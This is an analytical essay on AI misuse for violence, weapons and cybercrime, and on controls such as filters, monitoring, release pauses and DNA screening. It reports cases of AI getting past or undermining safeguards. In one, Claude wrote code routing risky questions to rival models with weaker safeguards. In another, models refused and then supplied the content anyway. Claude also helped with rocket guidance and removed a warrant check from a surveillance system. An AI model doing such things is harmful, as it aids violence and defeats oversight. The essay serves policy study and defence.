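Tech Against Terrorism, Hadley's organisation, tracks publicly known cases. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 by July 2026 in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant" for mass violence, terrorism or other violent extremism. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths.

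The press release doesn't define "linked to", which could mean at least three things:

- The attacker used AI for something before the attack.
- AI supplied information or material that the attacker used in the attack.
- The victims would have lived if the attacker had not had AI.

"Operational assistant" suggests the second meaning. Only the third would measure uplift, and it is by far the hardest to establish. For example, DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. This links the attack to AI in some sense, but the attacker could have carried out the stabbing without a chatbot or a manifesto.

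Many attackers would have used AI even if it had made no difference to them, because so many people use it. If 40% of people of an attacker's age and background use chatbots for everyday tasks, investigators should expect to find chatbot conversations on about 40% of attackers' phones. Small Wars Journal cites research by Broekaert and Webber that found a significant rise in AI-assisted plots during 2025. AI could be encouraging or enabling plots, but the same rise would occur if the total number of plots stayed the same and more plotters used chatbots.

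Comparing AI-assisted plots with other plots would help more. If the assisted plots got further or killed more people, that would be some evidence of uplift, though imperfect, because a careful planner is more likely both to research an attack with AI and to carry it out competently.

The tracker could also miss many cases. It includes only public ones, and police may never find out that an attacker ran a model on his own computer, where no company keeps a record. It could also overstate AI's role compared with other sources of information, since a chatbot conversation leaves clearer evidence than a library visit and makes a better news story.

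The seventy deaths equal about 1.3% of the 5,582 people whom terrorists killed in 2025 alone, and the tracker also covers mass violence that isn't terrorism. The average is about two deaths per case, but a single attack could account for most of the total. The count shows that some violent people use AI for practical help, but not that AI has made violence deadlier.

Some cases don't fit the idea that the danger comes from the user. Ingram describes Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who drove to a storage site near Miami's airport in September 2025, armed and in tactical gear. He believed that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious, that it loved him and that a truck was bringing its robot body. No truck came, and he died by suicide three days later. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gemini gave him these beliefs and sent him to the site. Google says the chatbot identified itself as AI and repeatedly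 referred him to a crisis line. No court has ruled on the claims.

The argument that users are the main danger is about what AI adds to the abilities of people who already want to do harm. If the lawsuit's claims are true, the system gave a motive to a man who had used it for shopping lists and travel plans two months earlier, so screening for users with violent aims would not have found him.

### What Anthropic saw on its own servers

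Companies can observe misuse more directly than interviewers can. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's investigators could see what users asked and what Claude produced, at least for accounts whose data the company kept. They usually couldn't see what people did with the answers, or what the same people asked other companies' models.

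Five of the cases concern biology:

- A platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The application named civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute.
- A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages on a plan to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models confined this person to Anthropic's weakest ones.
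- Someone used Claude to draft a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening such a virus.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing related molecules, with the stated aim of developing medicines.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

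Anthropic says these people are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Any of the projects could lead to treatments or vaccines, and some could also help a weapons programme. Jacob Klein, who runs the company's threat intelligence team, told Volz he did not know whether the work on the mosquito-borne virus "was meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

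Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before its release, went much further, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence doesn't support such a firm description. The researchers hid where they were, which looks suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked country would have to do the same to use Claude for cancer research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

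Researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Even if an AI company knew what a user intended, it might not know what the user's government intended.

How much Claude helped also varied. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The person who drafted a grant application in an hour got more help, since this normally takes a scientist days or weeks, but writing an application is far short of doing an experiment. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is about to make a biological threat possible.

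Six more cases involve conventional weapons, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In China, one user drafted documents for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another built software for suppressing enemy air defences and, midway through, switched its default scenario to targets in Taiwan. The third collected public information about microwave weapons and their suppliers. In Russia, a small freelance team worked on a swarm of attack drones, and a procurement manager looked for ways to buy foreign goods for customers in government and the defence industry.

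The Yemeni case came closest to use. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to help develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because the group came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Volz writes that the context makes clear the group belonged to the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

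Outsiders can't check most of these accounts because Anthropic withholds names and conversations. The company also has an interest in the report, which presents it as vigilant and supports its preferred policy of offering the strongest biological abilities only to approved users. But the report is probably not just advertising, because it includes embarrassing failures. The operators of the biology platform were back within days of losing their accounts, and Claude then helped write code that sent risky questions to rival models with weaker safeguards.

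### Trained people, organised groups and states

Boko Haram's AI teams consisted of trusted specialists. Anthropic's biology cases involved professional scientists, and the users in its weapons-development cases already had expertise and access to hardware. Amodei's central figure, the disturbed loner who gains a virologist's abilities, doesn't appear in this evidence. The evidence therefore gives some support to the view that AI helps trained people first.

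The record is weaker evidence against Amodei's argument than it seems, though, because untrained people acting alone would be hard to find in these sources. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. If an untrained person openly asks for help causing a plague and a filter blocks the request, there is no story to publish, and the company doesn't say how often this happens. It does say that users who openly state malicious aims are often unsophisticated. Juelich interviewed members of an organisation, so she couldn't have found people who act alone.

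Boko Haram's decision to keep AI away from ordinary fighters is also ambiguous evidence about how much AI helps beginners. According to Small Wars Journal, the leaders restricted access to retain oversight, and a group that worries about spies and defectors has good reason to do that even if chatbots are useful to untrained fighters. The leaders may also have found that untrained fighters got poor results.

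The Yemeni group better illustrates how AI can fill a gap in skills. Its members knew about rockets but used Claude for work that would otherwise have required software engineers. This supports a weaker version of the user-side argument, in which AI supplies the missing skills to people who already have some of the ones they need. Such people are rarer than loners but more likely to complete their projects.

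Many of the most capable users in Anthropic's report worked for governments or in their interest. A consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million mobile phone SIM cards. He had Claude remove a feature that required a warrant before the system produced a file on someone. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic couldn't shut it down by banning the account.

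This was misuse by Google DeepMind's definition, because a customer acted against the developer's intent. But it was also a state gaining power over its citizens, which is what people who fear governments warn about. Rules for customers and rules for governments would both apply to it. The Houthis are similarly hard to classify, because they are a rebel movement that governs much of northern Yemen. Anthropic's cases are therefore good evidence that users are dangerous, but much weaker evidence that *non-state* users are the main danger.

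### Low-skilled criminals have gained usable tools

The best evidence that AI gives people abilities they lack comes from computer crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes criminals with few technical skills who used AI for complex work that would previously have taken "years of training", such as developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The full account, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), includes a case in which someone sold AI-generated ransomware as a service to buyers who needed even less skill than the seller.

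In another case from that report, criminals used Claude's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations within a month and demand money, according to OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. The victims included healthcare organisations and emergency services.

By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The table shows what the company reports about the people behind four of its cases.

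| Offenders | Background | What they did with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking political activist, alone | Not stated | Broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records, some of them about people's political opinions |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Experienced data thieves | Took data from thousands of organisations by breaking into one software supplier |
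| A Russian-speaking criminal operation | Earlier attacks on hotel-booking and financial companies | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Computing students, one with an internship at a security company | Targeted about 50 organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a security product |

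None of these offenders was clearly a beginner. The students were studying a relevant subject, and both criminal groups had done this kind of work before. The cases show that small teams and individuals can now do what once took a large organisation, so AI has reduced the labour needed more than the skill needed. The 2025 ransomware is better evidence about people who started with few skills.

The effect on labour is clearest in fraud. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and in two weeks of April 2026 these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages over the two weeks, or about 170,000 a day. If one employee could manage 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 employees. Flirting by text takes no rare expertise, so the studio gained almost entirely in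 scale.

Evidence on cybercrime also lacks a counterfactual. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals without AI, and opportunistic hackers were scanning the internet for weak systems long before chatbots existed. The comparison is still easier than in Nigeria, because investigators can sometimes see whether a person or an AI did the work. In one series of thefts by a ShinyHunters affiliate, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A criminal who gives a general order and leaves the rest to an agent has plainly gained something from using it.

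### Why software is easier to turn into harm

A model can produce a finished cyberweapon because a cyberweapon is code. An agent can also run the code, read any error messages and try again. For a biological weapon, a model can only give advice, and a person still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

Software also gives fast and cheap feedback. Suppose that each attempt at a task has an independent 2% chance of success.

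- An agent that makes 100 attempts in a day has a 1 − 0.98^100 = 87% chance of at least one success.
- A person in a laboratory who makes one attempt a week for eight weeks has a 1 − 0.98^8 = 15% chance.

The chance of success per attempt is the same, and only the number of attempts differs. Failed attempts are also less dangerous for the hacker, who can usually close the program. A terrorist who makes a mistake with explosives or a pathogen may kill himself or attract the police.

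Finished software is easy to copy, so one skilled person can equip thousands of unskilled ones. Ransomware sellers make their money this way. Tacit knowledge can't be copied like software, as the staff of the Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan found.

Hackers can also choose among a huge number of targets. The Russian-speaking group that attacked 30 AI companies found one method that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against the others. An attacker who needs only one badly protected victim can succeed with mediocre tools, but someone trying to make a biological virus has to get every step right in the same project.

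Cybercrime is profitable, so many people are willing to use AI for it, but far fewer want to kill thousands of strangers. AI's rapid spread among criminals is therefore weak evidence of how many people would use it for mass murder.

Rockets are harder to test than software but easier to test than biological work. The Yemeni group could write guidance code with Claude and fly its rocket in a simulation as often as it liked, but had to build and fire a real one to learn whether the design worked. Each failure used up a rocket, though the group could bring the results back to Claude and start again. Laboratory biology would become more like software if robots could run experiments cheaply and return the results to a model, and the record of cybercrime suggests that people with bad intentions would then adopt these tools quickly.

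## Where can a dangerous user be stopped?

Developers, suppliers and the police can each intervene before a dangerous user carries out an attack. A developer chooses whether to release a model and what to train it on. After release, refusals, filters and monitoring stop some requests. Sellers of physical supplies can turn a customer away, and the police can arrest him. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) compares such controls to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a stack lets little through unless the holes line up.

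A second control adds less protection if the people who get past the first can also get past the second. Suppose 1,000 people a year want help with an attack, and two controls each stop 90% of them. Only 10 people get past both if the controls fail independently, but 100 do if the same people get past each one. Skilled and well-funded attackers are probably closer to the second case, because whatever gets them past one control may help with the next. Layers of control should therefore work best against unskilled people, who are the main concern of the user-side argument.

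### Releasing a model or holding it back

A company can prevent all outside customers from misusing a model by not releasing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the filters "were not yet at the standard" that Amodei thinks more capable models require.

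Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The release pause does more to prevent misuse, because customers can't misuse a finished model they can't access.

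A release pause makes scientists and people who defend computer networks wait along with everyone else, and the company loses sales. A pause protects the public only while nobody else offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic, but he doesn't rely on it. In June he called for compulsory testing for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. His November outline for a law adds independent evaluators who work inside the companies, and a power to slow development.

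For now the main American commitments are voluntary. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could find weaknesses in a company's filters before attackers do, and could also notice misconduct by the company, so the Accord should appeal to people who fear developers as well as people who fear users. But all six companies are American, and the strongest open-weight model is Chinese.

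### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to make a model less capable of harm by removing dangerous material from its training data. Refusals leave dangerous information in the model. If the model was never trained on that information, an attacker who gets past the refusals gains less, even when the model is no longer on the developer's servers.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web (October 2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model missed about twice as much of the test as it otherwise would have, but it still scored far higher than its predecessor, which got 33%.

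A likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that understands how software works can deduce much of how to break it, and no developer would remove programming from the training data. This method might work better in biology when a dangerous ability depends on a few specialised results that a model couldn't work out for itself. But removing those results would also make the model less useful to vaccine developers, and an AI agent that can search the internet might find them anyway.

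### Refusals and filters

Refusals are part of a model's trained behaviour, while filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Both work when a user makes a request, before any harm is done. But both can fail, and people can remove them from models they run themselves.

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the first benchmark, or standard test, devoted to terrorist misuse of AI. It covered nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models to requests based on real terrorist activity. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. About a third of the responses gave help that the organisation judged usable and beyond what a web search easily finds. In 15% of cases a model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway, so counting every response that opened with a refusal as safe would have overstated the models' safety.

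Two of the 27 models were open-weight, with their safeguards already removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raised the average. If all the help they gave was usable, the other 25 models gave usable help in about 28% of cases. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight model Falcon3 ranked safest. Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed did not distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, at least in the versions their developers released.

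Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third in some other categories, such as edged weapons and obtaining firearms. The low rate for edged weapons may be reasonable, since people don't need a chatbot's help to use a knife. The low rate for firearms is harder to defend, because guns account for so many terrorist killings, and it supports Brobst's complaint that companies have neglected ordinary attacks.

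This was a pilot, and Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. The test covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. It asked only single questions, in English, so it didn't measure Hadley's main worry, a long conversation in which the model corrects a user's mistakes. With only about 90 responses per model, chance alone could move a model's score by some ten percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

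The pilot could also overstate the danger. Assessors judged the help by reading it, and nobody tested whether a person could use it. The benchmark therefore measured what help models will provide, not uplift as trials define it.

A refusal rate is also a poor summary of safety because it ignores how much help a model gives when it doesn't refuse. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests but gives expert guidance in the other 5% may be more dangerous than one that refuses 60% and gives only vague advice in the rest. For this reason, Tech Against Terrorism wants tests to measure how serious the help is. Tests should also count refusals of harmless questions, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on any test made up only of dangerous requests.

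Strict filters hinder legitimate users. A virologist who develops vaccines asks many of the questions an attacker would ask, and a historian of terrorism or a content moderator has good reasons to discuss attacks. If a filter wrongly blocks even 1% of a laboratory's questions, staff who ask 200 a day will be blocked about twice a day, and some will switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

### Monitoring and identity checks

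A filter that examines one answer at a time can miss a plan that develops over several weeks. A company that monitors accounts can look at the whole pattern, ban the user and, in serious cases, call the police. Anthropic found the cases in its misuse reports through monitoring.

The trouble is that dangerous users are so rare. Take a company with 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and a monitoring system that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

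- It flags 99 of the 100 plotters.
- It also flags about 100,000 innocent people.
- Only about 1 in 1,000 of the people flagged is planning anything.

If each case took ten minutes to review, eight full-time employees could get through all of them in a year, which would cost a large company little. The loss of privacy would be a more serious problem, because strangers would read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people, some of whom had asked about illness, politics or their own violent thoughts. If the company sent every case to the police unreviewed, the police would get about 1,000 false leads for each real one.

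Reviewers also sometimes fail to act on a real danger. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooting in which the attacker had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan. OpenAI did not contact the local police beforehand, although its own safety team had recommended it. Somebody had apparently noticed the danger, and the failure was in deciding how to respond. A clear legal threshold for reporting would make such decisions easier, but it would have to be high enough that people with dark thoughts still felt able to talk about them.

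Bans work poorly if a banned user can open another account, as the operators of the biology platform in Anthropic's report did within days. Identity checks make this harder. They also let a company give verified users, such as vaccine researchers, answers that it withholds from strangers. Zakaria and colleagues mention an early-stage proposal called "Know Your Scientist", which borrows from the rules banks follow against money laundering and puts more weight on who the user is than on what each request contains.

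Such a scheme would help scientists at well-known institutions most. Students in poor countries and researchers without a university address would find it harder to qualify. The scheme is also weak against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the government researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed any credential check.

### Why open-weight models divide the experts

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its controls on use, because it can no longer monitor users, ban anyone or recall the model.

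One argument for publishing weights is that they are useful. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company, and a university can study the model's inner workings or adapt it to a neglected language. Users also keep the model if its developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or stops serving their country.

People who fear concentrated power see a further benefit in models that nobody can recall, because nobody can take them away from a newspaper, an opposition party or a small country. People who fear users are alarmed that nobody can take them away from a terrorist either. The dispute is partly about values and partly about numbers, such as how many people would use an unmonitored model to kill and how likely the owners of closed models are to abuse their position. More safety testing would help us estimate the first number, but we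 would learn little from it about the second.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap for computer security.

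This gap limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, good safeguards may provide only three to seven months before people can download a model with a similar ability. Governments and companies could use that time to repair vulnerable software or tighten the sale of dangerous supplies. The estimate is rough, because general benchmarks don't measure how well a model can guide a novice through months of laboratory work. It also compares only public models, so if Anthropic and its rivals held back their new models, the measured gap would shrink even if open-weight developers progressed no faster.

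Developers of open-weight models often argue that one more release adds little risk when similar models are already available. This may be true of each release, but many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could leave the most dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did, or delay release until defences have improved. It could also test what its model will do without safeguards before deciding what to publish. Tech Against Terrorism wants controls on evaluation and distribution, and asks governments to treat the circulation of models without safeguards as a major national security concern. Websites that host models could refuse to carry models without safeguards, which would reduce casual access but would not remove copies already on private computers.

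### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want, which the company then makes and posts to them. To screen an order, the seller compares the sequence with those linked to dangerous organisms or toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening controls a physical product, so it works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. This makes it one of the few controls that still work after a dangerous model has become public.

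Large suppliers formed a group in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily. The US government turned this into a condition of research funding in 2024, and on 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

- Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
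- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

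The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he finds some of its key terms vague and expects it to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers.

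The policy's largest weakness is that it binds only people who take federal money. About 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A lone attacker doesn't have a federal grant, so the direct legal duty falls on the people least likely to be the attacker Amodei describes. The policy can still affect him indirectly, because a supplier that has to screen its federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes that many will. But nothing requires suppliers to screen everyone, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

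Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. A House bill followed in August and was referred to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. A law would also last longer than the present policy, which a future president could change.

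Other governments have acted at different speeds. Much of the table comes from Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). The Star reported the British plans in *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

| Place | Rule on screening | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Required for purchases with federal life-science funding | Issued in November 2026, full effect in October 2027 |
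| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance from 2024 | Ministers were considering a legal duty in August 2026 |
| European Union | Proposed duty for all sellers and makers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Proposed duty within a wider bill on gene technology | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national policy | Some large suppliers have joined the industry's voluntary scheme |

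A strict American screening law could also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States make 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers who wanted to keep those customers would have to screen too, so the law might reach about half of all orders.

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably higher, since large suppliers commonly screen and small ones may do so without advertising it. But suppliers that don't screen weaken the whole system, because its protection depends heavily on the least careful suppliers.

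*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants policies to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't tell which suppliers are lax. That last goal is sensible, but the public can't easily judge a system whose weak points are secret.

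Screening burdens legitimate researchers less than most other controls. Most orders contain nothing suspicious, and Sentinel Bio's goals include keeping DNA cheap and easy for honest customers to buy. Researchers who work on dangerous organisms will still have to explain themselves more often, and small suppliers may struggle with costs that large ones can absorb. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that the supplier pays for screening while all of society benefits. A supplier that skips screening can undercut one that doesn't, which is a strong reason to make it compulsory.

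*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Such an estimate depends heavily on how likely the analysts think an attack is. If they had overestimated that risk tenfold, the benefit would be only about 35p per £1.

Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces an open letter from June, signed by people ranging from the heads of major AI companies to AI sceptics. The signatories call the evidence about current risk "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. They also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace an attack to its source. Fear of being traced may deter some people.

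Screening DNA orders can't stop everyone, because buying synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous organism, and screening does nothing about guns, bombs or computer attacks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic. Both would help against natural as well as deliberate outbreaks, and would limit the damage if every earlier control failed.

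### Police and intelligence work

The police can act on evidence that no AI company or DNA supplier has, such as a threat made at school, a suspicious purchase or a call from a worried relative. They matter most for ordinary attacks, which are planned with maps and timetables that a filter can't sensibly block. They also don't need to know whether an attacker used a model or which one he used.

AI may make plotters harder to catch, since a plotter with a chatbot needs fewer accomplices who might inform on him, and no company can report one who runs the model on his own computer. Relatives, teachers and counsellors then become more important. Ingram, the former State Department official, points out that in July 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security cut $18.5 million from the centre that runs the only federal grant programme for building local prevention capability. The department called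 the grants wasteful and misdirected. Ingram accepts that some of them may have deserved to be cut, but thinks the timing was poor.

Governments also need to know what terrorists are doing with AI. In November 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require yearly assessments of how terrorist organisations use generative AI (The Algemeiner, *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*, 2025). These assessments could show which other controls need more money, though they wouldn't stop an attack themselves.

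Relying on the police is dangerous because they will demand ever more information. An agency that can search everybody's conversations with AI would catch some attackers, but it could also find journalists' sources and political opponents. Requiring a court order for each search would reduce this danger but slow the police somewhat.

### Who wants which controls

People's fears largely determine which of these costs they are prepared to accept.

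| Main fear | Controls that fit it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people with biological weapons | Held-back releases, strict filters, compulsory DNA screening | Biologists lose time and access |
| More and deadlier ordinary attacks | Refusals on conventional weapons, account monitoring, police work | Many false alarms and less privacy |
| Trained scientists and insiders | Identity checks, supervision at work, records of DNA orders | Trusted people pass most checks |
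| Companies and governments that own the models | Outside audits, legal limits on surveillance, open-weight models | Nobody can recall a published model |
| Systems that escape human control | Pauses in training, outside evaluators, limits on AI that improves AI | Benefits arrive later, and existing models stay available |

The sharpest conflict is over access. Identity checks and monitoring give companies more power over their customers. Publishing a model's weights spreads that power but makes most controls on customers useless. Technical improvements are unlikely to remove this conflict completely, but leaving dangerous material out of training makes it less severe, because the developer can then publish a model that is less useful to an attacker.

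Other measures serve several groups at once. An outside auditor can check a company's filters and the company's own conduct in one visit. DNA screening doesn't require anyone to read private conversations or decide who may use AI, and it gives AI companies no new power over their customers. People who think practical skill is still the main barrier can support it too, since it acts on the physical work they consider hardest. For anyone worried about biological attacks, the priority should probably be to extend screening to customers without federal funding, which in the United States takes an act of Congress.

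## How large do experts judge the risk to be?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives yearly probabilities for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimates cover 2028 and come from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts came from places including leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry about the subject more than other biologists do, so the sample could lean towards concern.

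The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or about 1 in 330. The institute then asked how the answer would change under various assumptions about AI:

- If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%.
- If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, it rose to 1.25%.
- If AI did that but governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards, it fell back to 0.4%.

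The order of the first two figures is odd, because a model that does well in an exam should be much less alarming than one that enables half of all untrained people to make a virus. The gap is small enough to be noise, but the experts clearly took the exam seriously. They may have read a high score as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general.

In the third scenario, safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. These safeguards would require companies to keep the weights of frontier models private and defend the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards. Major economies would also have to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers. As of December 2026, anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the American screening rule covers only buyers with federal money. The 0.4% figure therefore assumes stronger safeguards than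 those now in place.

### The exam result came early

Most participants didn't expect a model to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

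Taken literally, the study now implies a risk of 1.5% a year. But the experts presumably chose that figure because they expected a model that passed the exam to be useful in a laboratory too. Active Site's trial later found no clear benefit there, which weakens the link between passing the exam and that level of risk.

In a later survey by the same institute, Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people who had predicted Active Site's results how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the virology exam months before. This suggests that forecasters did not simply move to the higher figure, but these were not the same respondents as in the first study, and some may not have known about o3's score.

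After learning the results of the trial, 65 of the respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted its results most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

The forecasters also estimated the risk on the assumption that someone repeated the trial with newer models and more novices succeeded.

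| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median yearly chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the success rate adds roughly 0.2 percentage points of risk. Extrapolating to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. That would mean only about a third of the risk at a 5% success rate depends on novices. The rest could come from laboratory accidents, which the definition includes, or from states and trained scientists. At a 50% success rate, novices would account for most of the risk.

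This inference is rough, because a group's medians needn't be consistent with one another. Still, it suggests that these forecasters don't see untrained users as the main source of biological danger today, but would if models became much better at teaching.

### How companies set thresholds

AI companies define a dangerous level of ability in advance and commit to stronger protections once a model reaches it, without waiting for forecasters to agree on a probability. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic science or engineering backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to Anthropic's report on its protections. OpenAI's "High" level in biology was the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm.

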